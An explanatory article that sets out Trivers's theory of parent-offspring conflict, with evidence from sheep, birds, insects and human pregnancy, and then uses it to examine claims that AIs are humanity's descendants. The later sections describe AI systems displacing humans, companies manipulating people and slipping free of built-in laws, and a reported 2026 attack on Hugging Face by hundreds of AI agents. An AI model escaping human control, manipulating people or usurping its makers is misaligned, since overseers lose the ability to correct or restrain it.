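# Parent-offspring conflict as an analogy for humans and the AIs they create

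## Why did Trivers expect parents and offspring to conflict?

Parent-offspring conflict is a theory in evolutionary biology that explains why natural selection can set parents and their children at odds, even though parents pass on their genes mainly through their children. People who discuss artificial intelligence compare humans and AIs to parents and children because humans make these systems, shape them early and may come to depend on their goodwill. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes a kind of parenting for AI in which humans gradually loosen their control. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to a book on AI risk, describes the hope that AIs will be good to humans as their "parents" and rejects it.

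The American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers set out his theory, which is about living things that reproduce sexually, in a 1974 paper called *Parent-Offspring Conflict*. Skeptic's *Robert L. Trivers, Evolutionary Biologist Who Transformed the Science of Social Behavior* (2026) traces much of the foundation of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, to a series of four papers that began in 1971 and ended with this one. Before the 1974 paper, biologists had mostly looked at parental care from the parent's side. They reasoned that a parent that divides its effort well leaves more descendants, and they treated the young as recipients of whatever the parent had evolved to give. Trivers asked how selection would also act on the young.

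### The terms

*Parental investment* is anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and lowers the parent's ability to invest in others. Milk is the obvious example, but an hour on guard or a risky attack on a predator can also qualify. An act that helps one offspring without reducing the parent's ability to invest in any other, present or future, is not parental investment, and selection does not favor conflict over it.

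*Relatedness*, written r, is the chance that a relative carries a given gene by common descent. It differs from the proportion of DNA that two animals share, which is very high even between unrelated members of the same species. For full siblings r is 1/2, because any gene that one of them got from a parent had a 1/2 chance of also going to the other. For half-siblings with the same mother, the chance is 1/2 for genes from her and zero for genes from their different fathers, so r is the average, 1/4.

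*Inclusive fitness* is an individual's own reproductive success plus its effects on relatives' success, each weighted by relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964, along with the rule that selection favours costly help when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Inclusive fitness is easy to miscalculate. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that each offspring should count only once, credited to the individual whose action made the difference. A bird that helps at its sister's nest gets credit for the extra nieces. If the sister later returns the favour, she gets credit for the offspring her help adds, and a biologist who credits them to both birds will overestimate the advantage of helping.

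Wild and West also call inclusive fitness an approximation, in the sense that selection leads organisms to look *as if* they were designed to maximise it. When biologists write that a calf "prefers" more milk or "discounts" its siblings, they mean only that calves that behaved this way, without calculating anything, left more copies of their genes than calves that did not.

### The nursing calf

Trivers's example is a caribou calf nursing from its mother. Let B be the benefit of further nursing, which Trivers measured by the calf's chance of surviving, and let C be the cost, in the same units, to the mother's ability to produce other calves. For a newborn, B is large and C is small. As the calf grows, B falls because it learns to feed itself, and C may rise because a bigger calf needs more from its mother. At some point C exceeds B.

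The mother should stop nursing when it reduces her other calves' survival more than it improves this one's. She is equally related to all her calves, so the same gain in survival counts equally for her whether it goes to this calf or next year's. If she nursed past that point, she would leave fewer descendants.

The calf is fully related to itself but related by only 1/2 to a full sibling, so for the calf the benefit counts in full and the cost counts at half. It gains from nursing as long as B > C/2. When B/C is between 1/2 and 1, selection on the mother favours weaning, while selection on the calf favours getting more milk. Selection on both favours nursing when B/C is above 1 and weaning when it is below 1/2, because even the calf then loses more through its siblings than it gains for itself. If the mother has each calf by a different father, the cost counts at only a quarter for the calf,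 and they disagree down to B/C = 1/4.

The same result follows from Hamilton's rule if we treat a calf that stops suckling as an altruist. It gives up B so that its siblings gain C, and selection favours the sacrifice only when rC > B. *Troubled sleep* (Haig, 2014) derives the result at the level of the gene. A gene in the mother that prolongs nursing has an even chance of being in each of her offspring, so it spreads if B > C. A gene in the calf that prolongs nursing is certain to be in the calf that gets the milk but has only a chance r of being in the calf that goes without, so it spreads if B > rC. The two conditions give different results exactly when r < B/C < 1.

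Since the ratio of benefit to cost falls from a large number at birth to nearly zero later, it has to pass through the range where mother and calf disagree. Trivers therefore expected conflict over weaning even with a good mother, a healthy calf and a good season. He also expected conflict to grow over the period of care.

The calf values its mother's losses at one half because of its relatedness to its siblings, not its relatedness to her. Its relatedness to its mother is 1/2 whoever fathers the next calf, yet the conflict widens if the father changes, because the two calves are then only half-siblings. If all of a mother's calves were genetically identical, each would still be related to her by 1/2, but r between siblings would be 1. The calf would then count a loss to the others as heavily as a loss to itself, and the conflict would vanish. It would also vanish if there were no siblings,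 present or future, because in Trivers's model the mother would have nothing to save her milk for. Haig accordingly describes parent-offspring conflict as sibling rivalry that works through the parent.

Parents and offspring can conflict even over a sibling who hasn't been born yet. Quillette's *The Many Roots of Our Suffering* (2026), an essay on Trivers by the psychologist Steven Pinker, describes a baby Jack who would take all his mother's milk, while she keeps something back for an unborn Jill. Haig studies this conflict in humans. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a younger sibling was born that year, compared with 4% if none was. A longer gap between births is clearly good for the older child, but the mother may still leave more surviving children with a shorter one, because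 the extra births can outweigh the extra deaths. Haig therefore takes up an older suggestion that babies evolved to wake and feed at night partly because this delayed the next baby.

### How far apart the two optima lie

In weaning, parent and offspring disagree about when the parent should stop giving milk. Trivers extended the argument to how much a parent should give at any one time. Suppose that x units of milk give a caribou calf a benefit B = 4√x and impose a cost C = x on the mother's other offspring. These numbers are invented for illustration and come neither from Trivers's paper nor from real caribou. Because of the square root, each extra unit of milk benefits the calf less than the one before.

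The mother does best where B − C is greatest. The slope of 4√x is 2/√x and the slope of the cost is 1, so she should stop where 2/√x = 1, which gives x = 4. A calf with full siblings does best where B − C/2 is greatest, so 2/√x = 1/2 and x = 16. For a calf with half-siblings, 2/√x = 1/4 and x = 64.

| Milk, x | Mother (B − C) | Calf with full siblings (B − C/2) | Calf with half-siblings (B − C/4) |
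|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 16 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | −32 | 0 | 16 |

Both mother and calf gain when the calf's milk increases from 1 unit to 4. Increasing it from 4 to 16 raises the calf's payoff from 6 to 8 but lowers the mother's from 4 to 0. This disputed range matches the one in the weaning argument if each further unit of milk is considered separately. At 4 units, the next unit brings as much benefit as cost, and at 16, it brings half as much benefit as cost. Too much milk would also lower the calf's own payoff. With full siblings, a calf that got 64 units would have a payoff of 0, compared with 6 on the 4 units its mother would have chosen.

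The fourfold gap between 4 and 16 comes from using a square-root curve and is not a prediction, but the two optima also differ on other curves with diminishing returns. Kölliker and colleagues (2015) describe the general case in *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment*. For full siblings, the parent's optimum is where the trade-off between present and future young has a slope of −1, and the offspring's is where it has a slope of −2. If the trade-off is a straight line, parent and offspring agree at some slopes. The numbers in a popular summary that Pinker uses, in which the parent wants half for Jack and half for Jill while each child wants two thirds for itself, also depend on the curve. Each child's preferred share is two thirds if its benefit grows with the logarithm of its share, but four fifths if it grows with the square root.

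Trivers found that the same discount applies to the sex of the offspring. In a species where a son takes as much parental investment as two daughters and, at equilibrium, leaves twice as many descendants as one daughter, the mother is indifferent between a son and two daughters. The offspring, however, would do better as a son. As a son it gets 2, while as a daughter it gets 1 for itself plus half of the 1 its sister gets, for a total of 1.5.

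The argument shows that mother and calf have different optimal amounts of milk, but it doesn't determine how much the calf actually gets. Biologists later disagreed about which side prevails.

### Conflict over character

The argument about milk also applies to any behaviour of the child that affects the parent's other relatives, and much of its behaviour does. Suppose a child can help its sibling, with benefit B to the sibling and loss C to itself. The parent is equally related to both, so it gains whenever B exceeds C, but the child gains only when B exceeds 2C. If the benefit is 3 and the loss is 2, the mother should therefore encourage the child to help, and the child should avoid helping. Selfish acts create a similar conflict. The parent should discourage a selfish act as soon as the sibling loses more than the child gains, while the child should refrain only when the sibling loses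 more than twice what the child gains.

With more distant relatives the gap widens. A mother is related by 1/4 to her sister's child and by 1/2 to her own, so she should favour her child's helping that cousin whenever B exceeds 2C. Her child is related to the cousin by 1/8, and should help only when B exceeds 8C. Any kindness whose benefit is between two and eight times its cost is a cause of dispute. (The father, who is normally no relation of his wife's nephews and nieces, has no stake in the kindness at all and on these sums should side against it.)

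So parents should want their children to be more generous to kin, and less selfish, than selection on the children would make them. Trivers therefore saw socialisation as parents trying to mould each offspring in ways that raise the parents' own inclusive fitness, while offspring evolve to resist some of that moulding and to mould their parents and siblings in turn. The usual view was that adults were passing on their culture to a child who did not yet know better. A struggle over a child's manners, which others had seen as a conflict between culture and the child's biology, could then be a conflict between the biological interests of parent and child.

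Trivers distinguished teaching from moulding. A child has every reason to accept instruction that serves it, such as which berries are poisonous, and selection should favour children who are eager to learn it. It has reason to resist only where its interests and its parent's diverge. Parents benefit from presenting all of it as teaching, since this lowers resistance. The distinction is therefore hard to apply in practice. A mother who tells her son to share his food may be teaching him something that will bring him far more than he gives up, or she may be moving food to where it serves her better. She would use the same words in both cases, and telling them apart would require the values of B and C, which neither of them knows. A child that resisted everything would do badly, because parents have more experience and most of what they pass on is useful.

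The theory also doesn't make the parent's side the fair one. A mother is even-handed among her young because she is equally related to all of them. She favors them over her nephews and nieces, so she is partial too, though less than her child is.

### What the weaker party can do

A calf cannot take milk from its mother by force, because it is smaller and less experienced than she is and she controls the milk. Trivers therefore expected offspring to compete by psychological means. They can do this because their own condition is the one thing they know better than their parents do.

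Offspring signal their needs honestly at first, and both sides benefit when parents respond. A parent that feeds the hungry chick first and leaves the full one alone gets more out of the same food, so selection favours parents that attend to cries of hunger and signs of contentment. But once parents respond to crying, an offspring can cry when it merely wants more than is optimal for the parent to give, and can withhold its smile until it gets what it wants. Selection then favours parents that can tell real need from exaggerated need, and after that offspring whose exaggeration is harder to detect. Trivers thought that practice would help the parents, since a mother who has raised several young has encountered these tactics before.

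Offspring may also try to get more care by acting younger. Because B/C falls as offspring age, a parent should give more to an infant than to a juvenile, so a juvenile that returns to infantile gestures may get the care it would have received when younger. Psychologists call this behaviour in children regression, and Trivers suggested that it might be a way of extracting parental investment.

Begging generally still carries information about need, though this reasoning might lead one to expect otherwise. *Juvenile honest food solicitation and parental investment as a life history strategy* (2018) notes that needier young beg harder in many species, and treats this as a puzzle because Trivers's conflict gives the young a motive to overstate their need. One proposed solution is that begging itself reduces the beggar's payoff. Suppose the invented calf lost half a unit of benefit to bleating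 for every unit of milk it obtained. Its payoff would then be 4√x − x/2 − x/2, the same expression as its mother's, and its best demand would drop from 16 units to her 4. The calf's payoff from those 4 units would be 4, compared with 6 if it could get them without bleating. Biologists still disagree about whether real begging reduces the payoff by anything like enough.

Offspring also benefit from reading their mother's condition. One that drains an exhausted mother ends up with fewer siblings, so it gains by demanding less when she is weak. *Cues of Maternal Condition Influence Offspring Selfishness* (2014) makes this point, and adds that conflict can turn the exchange into "information warfare", with exaggerated signals that take resources to produce. Both follow from partial relatedness, which gives parent and offspring enough shared interest to make communication worthwhile but not enough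 to make it fully trustworthy.

Trivers also saw that parents may press care on offspring that would do better without it. In some birds and mammals, grown young stay at home and help to rear their siblings instead of breeding. Suppose a young bird that stays adds 3 surviving full siblings to its mother's brood but gives up 4 chicks of its own. The mother is related by 1/2 to her own young and by 1/4 to her grandchildren, so she gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and loses 4 × 1/4 = 1. The helper is related by 1/2 to both its siblings and its own chicks, so it gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and loses 4 × 1/2 = 2, and would do better to leave. The mother may do best to keep feeding and sheltering her grown offspring for longer than suits it, if that keeps it at the nest. Selection would favour offspring that refuse the food and leave to breed. Trivers thought that parents in some species, including humans, might go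 further and try to mould a child, against its own interests, into one that never reproduces.

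## Has the theory held up, and who wins the conflict?

Biologists now treat how far the optima of parent and offspring diverge and which side gets its way as separate questions. They call the range between the optima the battleground, and the outcome within it the resolution. Many biologists complained that the theory gave them little to test. By the mid-1990s, biologists were turning to the resolution, where a model can predict, for instance, how hard a hungry chick should beg and how much food its begging should bring.

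### Can a gene for taking more spread?

In 1974, the year of Trivers's paper, the American biologist Richard Alexander argued that parents would win. According to *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Manipulation* (2013), he also doubted that kin selection on the young was the main force behind insect societies with sterile workers.

Part of Alexander's case was genetic, as Bergstrom and Bergstrom explain in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?* (2000). A gene that makes a child take more than is best for its parent benefits the child during childhood. But when the child becomes a parent, its own children with the gene take too much from it. Alexander concluded that carriers of such a gene leave fewer descendants in the long run, so the gene cannot spread.

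Richard Dawkins replied in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that this disadvantage is real but doesn't settle the question. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ewe has two lambs by the same father, a year apart, each with a 0.50 chance of surviving. A rare gene makes the older lamb nurse for longer, which raises its chance to 0.56 and lowers the younger lamb's to 0.40. The ewe now rears 0.96 lambs on average instead of 1.

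Whether the gene spreads depends on how well the lambs that carry it survive. An older lamb with the gene has a 0.56 chance of surviving. A younger lamb with the gene suffers only if its older sibling also has it, which happens half the time, so its chance averages 0.45. The average for older and younger carriers together is 0.505, higher than the 0.50 for ordinary lambs, so the gene spreads.

These calculations include the loss Alexander pointed out. A ewe with the gene passes it to half her lambs, so she rears 0.98 lambs on average instead of 1. But 0.505 of those 0.98 carry the gene, compared with 0.50 for a gene that had no effect. Alexander was also right that everyone ends up worse off, because once every lamb has the gene, average survival drops to 0.48. Even then, a rare gene for restraint couldn't spread, because its carriers' average survival would be only 0.475. In a 1979 book,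 Alexander accepted Dawkins's point and withdrew the genetic argument.

### Do the interests really diverge?

Family squabbles are poor evidence for or against Trivers's theory. A juvenile's scream at weaning would be just as useful in a family without conflict if it showed the mother that the juvenile wasn't ready for solid food. Fights between nestmates can also benefit the mother when they remove a chick she could not have raised. Rebecca Kilner and Camilla Hinde, in a chapter of *The Evolution of Parental Care* (Royle, Smiseth and Kölliker, 2012), therefore set a stricter test. The optimal level of investment must differ for parent and offspring, and a shift from the usual level must raise the fitness of one while lowering that of the other.

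Evidence from wild Soay sheep and three turtle species supports the theory. Long-term records of the sheep show that selection favours larger litters when measured by the ewes' lifetime breeding success than when measured by the lambs'. When biologists hatched the turtles' eggs in incubators, they found that selection on the young generally favoured larger eggs than selection on the mothers did.

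Ants, bees and wasps offer a sharper test, because relatedness alone predicts the sex ratio that is best for the queen and the one that is best for her workers. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have no father, while sisters with the same father share all of his genes. If a queen has mated once, her workers are related to their sisters by 3/4 and to their brothers by only 1/4, whereas she is equally related to her sons and daughters. Selection on the queen therefore favours equal numbers of males and females among the young that will breed, while selection on the workers favours three females for every male. Each side can shift the ratio, the queen by controlling which eggs she fertilises and the workers by destroying male eggs.

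In mammals, the best evidence comes from conflict between the genes an offspring inherits from its mother and those it inherits from its father. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but an *imprinted* gene is active only when it comes from the mother, or only when it comes from the father. David Haig and Mark Westoby suggested in 1989 that this pattern arose from conflict over the mother's resources. If her next young may have a different father, a fetus that takes too much from her does less harm to the spread of its paternal genes than to the spread of its maternal genes.

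Kilner and Hinde describe two mouse genes that fit this closely. *Igf2*, active when it comes from the father, makes a protein that helps the fetus draw resources from its mother. When researchers switched off the father's copy, pups were born at 60% of normal size, while switching off the mother's copy made no difference. *Igf2r*, active when it comes from the mother, makes a receptor that removes the same protein. Pups without the mother's copy were 20–30% larger than normal, while those without the father's copy were normal size. The evidence for other imprinted genes is more mixed.

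Hofmeister, Cavinato and colleagues (2025) published a much larger test in humans, *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals*. For 109,385 people in the UK Biobank, a medical research database, they used relatives' DNA to work out which parent each stretch of the genome came from. They checked many of their findings in Estonia and Norway. They found 27 cases near imprinted genes in which a variant's effect depended on the parent it came from. In 19 of these, or 7 of 15 after removing overlaps, the maternal and paternal copies had opposite effects. One variant raised the odds of type 2 diabetes by 14% when it came from the father and lowered them by 9% when it came from the mother.

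All 19 involved growth or metabolism, where a conflict over a mother's resources should appear. Hofmeister and colleagues had chosen many such traits with this hypothesis in mind, which alone would produce some of the pattern, but growth and metabolism were still over-represented among the traits they tested. But they could not replicate any of eight effects that earlier studies had reported for birth weight, one of the traits closest to the original idea.

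### Strength, information and the harm a contest does

Alexander also argued that parents are bigger and stronger than their young and so are better placed to impose their will. This argument still stands, although his genetic one does not. It concerns how the conflict is resolved, and it holds where the young cannot respond. A turtle cannot influence the size of the egg it hatches from, and egg size in turtles lies very close to the mother's optimum.

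Most young can influence the outcome, though. Trivers pointed out that they know their own condition better than their parents do. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi added that a chick might blackmail its parents by screaming until they feed it, since the noise attracts predators and the parents could lose the chick.

Bergstrom and Bergstrom worked this idea into a model of sheep. If the ewe stops nursing before the lamb reaches a certain age, the lamb bleats until a wolf comes. The ewe then loses the lamb, so she leaves more descendants if she keeps nursing. A lamb that could reason wouldn't carry out this threat, and a ewe that could reason would know that and stop nursing early. But if genes fix the lamb's behaviour in advance, it bleats anyway.

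If separate, unlinked genes control what lambs demand and what ewes offer, and only one of them mutates at a time, any weaning age between the ewe's optimum and the lamb's can persist. A lamb that demands more than the ewes offer gets eaten, while one that settles for less misses out on milk that would benefit it. A ewe that offers less than the lambs demand loses her lamb, and one that offers more takes too much from her next lamb. The weaning age a species reaches would then depend largely on where it started, and the mother's size would give her no advantage.

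Mothers do win in this model if the genes for the two behaviours are so close together that offspring always inherit them as a pair. A mutant ewe that weans at her own optimum then loses only lambs without the mutation, because lambs with it don't protest. She may rear fewer lambs than her neighbours, but the mutation still spreads because the lambs killed by wolves carry the other version of the gene. This advantage shrinks when the genes are less closely linked, and genes for infant and maternal behaviour need not be near each other.

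The outcome in models of feeding also depends on who controls the food. In *scramble* models the chicks control it, and competing for it harms them. The parent brings more food than it otherwise would to reduce the competition, and the outcome lies between the parent's optimum and the chicks'. In *signalling* models the parent chooses which chick to feed and judges hunger by the begging. This works only if begging harms the beggar, and the parent can then feed at or near its own optimum. An early model by Geoff Parker and a colleague cycled without reaching a stable outcome. When parents respond to begging, selection favours chicks that exaggerate, and then parents that ignore begging. When parents ignore begging, selection favours chicks that ask only for what suits the parent, and then parents that respond again.

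In insect colonies, who wins depends partly on information and opportunity. When workers cannot tell the sex of the developing young, or have no chance to act on it, sex ratios are closer to the queen's optimum. Queens win in one bumblebee species, while in the wood ant *Formica truncorum*, colonies whose queen mated once have sex ratios close to the workers' optimum.

### What happens when chicks beg harder

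Canary parents rarely visit the nest and feed their chicks seed from the crop, which gives them a good deal of control. Kilner and Hinde report an experiment in which each of 21 pairs raised one brood of its own and one foreign brood. Foreign chicks that begged harder than the pair's own got little extra food and grew more slowly. Chicks in undisturbed nests avoid this wasted effort because they match their begging to their mother's generosity, probably because of substances she puts in the egg.

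That looks like a win for the mother, but canary mothers that had raised the more demanding foster chicks laid fewer eggs the following year, which suggests that the begging did get extra investment from them. *Coadaptation of Offspring Begging and Parental Provisioning* (2013) describes a similar experiment in which pairs of nests swapped chicks. Again the parents controlled the food and a mismatch harmed the chicks, but this time the swap did not affect the mothers' later egg-laying. The results may differ because the canaries in the earlier study had to raise two broods in the first year.

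Burying beetles also feed begging young, but there is some doubt about whether these parents and offspring are in conflict at all. *Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring* (2020) reports an experiment that repeatedly mismatched parents and larvae. The parents changed their behaviour only after prolonged disruption. One explanation is that parents and larvae are already near their optima and that begging mostly coordinates feeding with need. Control also seemed to pass from parents to larvae as the larvae grew.

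Even a clear result can be hard to assign to a model. A parent that feeds the chick in front may have lost control of the food (a scramble), or may be using position as a sign of hunger (signalling). *Passive and active parental food allocation in a songbird* (Parejo-Pulido, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) notes that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (2026) warns of a related weakness in experiments that change brood size, which may alter other traits along with parental care.

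### Pregnancy as a tug of war

Haig (1993), in *Genetic Conflict in Human Pregnancy*, argued that pregnancy, which biologists had commonly treated as cooperation, is also a contest between mother and fetus over nutrients. Early in pregnancy, cells from the fetus invade the lining of the womb and widen its arteries so that they can no longer constrict. The mother then cannot reduce the nutrient content of blood reaching the placenta without also reducing her own supply. The placenta can also release hormones directly into her blood.

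One of these hormones, human placental lactogen, makes the mother's body less responsive to insulin, which would keep her blood sugar high for longer after a meal and leave more for the fetus. She counters by producing more insulin. According to Haig, gestational diabetes develops when she can't produce enough. He similarly explained preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, as the result of a poorly nourished fetus driving more blood through the placenta.

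The New York Times (2006) reports that he compared the conflict to a tug of war in which both sides pull hard and the flag on the rope barely moves. This would explain why the placenta makes so much of this hormone to so little effect, and why babies who lack the genes for it have been born without complications. It also means that a stable outcome can hide much effort. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (2025) adds that as a fetus's maternal and paternal genes pull against each other, each extra pull may bring the body they share closer to intolerable damage.

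Recent tests support parts of the theory. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) examined about 3.55 million single births in the United States in 2022. The average baby weighed 3,272 grams, but newborn deaths were rarest between 3,500 and 3,700 grams. The average pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks, and deaths were rarest at 39 to 40 weeks. Family studies that Furness cites attribute 11–35% of the variation in the length of pregnancy to the fetus's genes and 13–23% to the mother's. These findings are consistent with the idea that a fetus benefits from staying in the womb a little longer than is best for its mother. But the birth records cover only outcomes for the baby, and a mother's health could affect both her baby's weight and its survival. Completing the case would require evidence that longer pregnancies reduce what mothers can do for their other children.

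Evidence of the arms race itself has been harder to find. In *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy*, Stadtmauer, Basanta and colleagues (2025) compared gene activity in single cells from the womb and placenta of six mammals, from opossum to human. If fetal signals and maternal receptors had each pushed the other to increase, their activity should have risen together. Few signal-receptor pairs followed that pattern, and the team found no general trend, although a test with six species could easily have missed one.

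Explanations of particular symptoms have also had mixed success. One proposal was that nausea in pregnancy is worst when an embryo is about to be rejected and signals strongly to avoid it. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* (2025), no known mechanism supports this, and the predicted link between nausea and weak embryos doesn't appear. A proposal that looks more promising is that nausea is a by-product of a fetal signal that escalated over evolutionary time. The signal is probably the protein GDF15, whose production seems to have increased more than a hundredfold in the lineage of monkeys and apes that includes humans.

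### Human families

Evidence is scarcest on how parents and children behave towards each other after birth. Models of honest begging usually assume that the young are alike in age and condition. *Cooperation and conflict in the human family* argues that this assumption limits the models' use for human families, where children of very different ages compete for the same parents.

*Commonly observed sex differences in direct aggression are absent or reversed* (2025) gives the theory some support. Males are usually the more aggressive sex outside the family, but between siblings the difference disappears or reverses. This fits a theory in which siblings compete for the same resources, and it counts against explanations based on social roles or competition for mates. The study leaves open whether aggression varies between full siblings, half-siblings and unrelated children who grow up together.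 That comparison would be a much more direct test, because Trivers's predictions depend on relatedness.

His account of socialisation is harder still to check, because a parent who presses a child to share may be moulding or teaching it. The two explanations differ only in finer predictions, such as whether a child should resist sharing with a half-sibling more than with a full one. But children with half-siblings often also have separated parents, a step-parent or a large age gap with the sibling, and any of these could produce the same resistance. Researchers can weigh a newborn or count the males in an ant colony, but it is far from clear how they would measure the number of descendants a child loses by learning to share.

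## Are AIs our descendants, and would they look after us?

The idea that machines could be humanity's children developed separately from Trivers's theory. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

Moravec started from the fact that humans inherit culture as well as genes. Culture here means everything people learn from one another and store in their heads, libraries and computers. It can change much faster than DNA, and inventions such as printing have sped it up, but it has always needed people to keep it going. Moravec expected that once intelligent machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies or the genes that build them. He called this a "genetic takeover" and wrote that our DNA would be "out of a job".

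Hans Moravec compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns that need constant attention, but he did not predict that they would be grateful for it when they grew up. He wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he seems to have welcomed the prospect.

### A pension from the robots

Five years later, in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described how people might live comfortably alongside such machines. He thought robots would do nearly all productive work by about 2050, so most people could no longer live on wages. He expected voters to tax the robot companies and pay themselves the proceeds as a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth" until the pension covered almost everyone.

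The robots would have no vote. Voters would also require every company to build laws into its software as part of its goals. Moravec imagined something like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, expanded to cover perhaps all of corporate law. A company built this way would have no motivation to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, the others would be required to suppress it, and antitrust rules would break up any that grew too large.

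Moravec named the worker castes of social insects and "self-sacrificing mothers of all species" as natural precedents for beings that are content to serve. But ant workers destroy their queen's male eggs when doing so helps pass on their own genes, and mothers wean their young, so neither serves without limit. An engineer might still build a machine that enjoys serving people, but these animals are poor evidence that its devotion would be unlimited.

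The pension is safe only as long as voters can keep the laws in force, and Moravec himself saw several weak points. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. Companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". In space, companies cut off from Earth would redesign themselves without direction from voters, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. Moravec expected most of them to stay decent, because a long-lived being profits from a good reputation. But he also expected them to absorb neighbours that fell behind, and thought this might be the usual fate of humans who left Earth late.

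The phrase "mind children" has come back into use in Silicon Valley, where it now means something closer to personal immortality. In the Guardian article *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a dinner party there at which all the guests worked in AI. According to one guest, the host marvelled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could now upload their minds instead. Moravec had also speculated about uploading, but he mainly forecast that machines would replace us.

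### Hanson's case for indulgence

The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He made an early version of the argument in a 2012 reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which a later post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reprints in full. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines far more capable than humans might destroy what humans value unless someone specifically programmed them to preserve it. Hanson replaced "machine" and "AI" in their warning with "descendant" and argued that it applied equally well to descendants.

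Hanson argued that humanity's power has grown at an accelerating rate, and that values change faster when power grows faster. Since people live at least as long as they used to, they now share their lifetimes with younger generations that are more powerful and less like them. Older people have always disliked this, he wrote, and parents have always tried to pass on their values, "with modest success". He thought AI would only intensify this old conflict. Hanson called those who want to hold back AI until they can fix its values "value totalitarians". He doubted that they could succeed and feared the concentration of power needed to try, though he accepted their approach as one of the options.

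In 2023 Hanson added an argument from evolution in a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He defined a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. On this definition, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Hanson argued that people are now giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, laughter, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build, so AIs will carry our genes onward. Natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones, so he concluded that fighting AIs because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. He compared it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

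Many readers objected that calling AIs our descendants was only a metaphor. Hanson replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, which covers anything that causes later things like itself. He accepted that if you kick a pebble and it knocks another pebble the same way, the second is technically your descendant, and so is a computer virus you write or a novel that your novel inspires. He considers these poor descendants, because they share few of your features or their line soon ends. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging inherit a lot from you, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Hanson thinks advanced AIs will do well on all of these criteria.

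### Descendants in which sense?

The post that reprints Hanson's 2012 reply also answers it. We could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but this would give us no reason to treat it like one. Someone who wants us to treat AIs as descendants has to show that they resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Hanson tries to do that with his list of good qualities, but this only shifts the dispute to whether AIs will have those qualities. His critics doubt that AIs will inherit much of what we care about, or that they will do little harm to our other descendants.

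Tim Tyler, who writes about the evolution of culture, objects to Hanson's definition of "genes". In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) he separates genes in the ordinary sense from memes, units of culture that spread by copying. A human body carries several lines of inheritance with different interests. AIs may continue our memes, but they do nothing to preserve our DNA and might end its line. Tyler therefore sees hostility to AIs as "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage", not as an evolutionary mistake. He adds that Hanson's definition would also count the bacteria we excrete from our gut as descendants, and nobody thinks selection favours looking after them.

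Tyler's point has a parallel in biology. A fetus's maternal and paternal genes share one body and still favour different outcomes, so it would be surprising if human DNA and human culture always favoured the same one. Hanson answers that DNA was only ever a temporary way of storing behaviour. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether a person should side with the genetic line or the cultural one. As one reader told Hanson, many people care about having human descendants because of instinct and tradition, neither of which leads them to care about artificial ones.

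The largest disagreement is over how different AI values might be from ours. Human generations have disagreed about gods and about whom it is right to kill. A commenter on the 2012 reply thinks these differences are trivial compared with the possibility of an AI that wants to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Another commenter notes that later generations of humans have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate earlier ones.

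The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to set out the strongest version of Hanson's position. In this version, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people or seize power, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice in favour of our own group. He argues that AIs will be more like us than the pessimists expect, because companies will shape them to fill jobs that humans designed for humans, and because laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. He also argues that future humans will be less like us than we expect. Hanson has posted a series of conversations about AI, which Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes as an attempt to treat fear of AI as one case of a general fear of changing values.

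Carlsmith thinks the first claim needs more argument. A system trained to do a job well need not share the values of the people who used to do it, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the real power. Events in 2026 support Carlsmith's doubt about restraint. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later disclosed further hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards. In 2023, Hanson had given frequent and detailed monitoring as a reason for calm.

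Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously but thinks it may support the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until the future held nothing we could recognise as good, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it more. He also argues that steering isn't always brainwashing. If a boulder is about to roll onto a button that creates a person with terrible values, and you divert it to a button that creates someone else, you haven't brainwashed anyone. He concedes that training an AI looks less like this, because it changes a mind that already exists. He calls parts of Hanson's critique "uncompelling and implausible", but he shares the discomfort about controlling what later minds will value.

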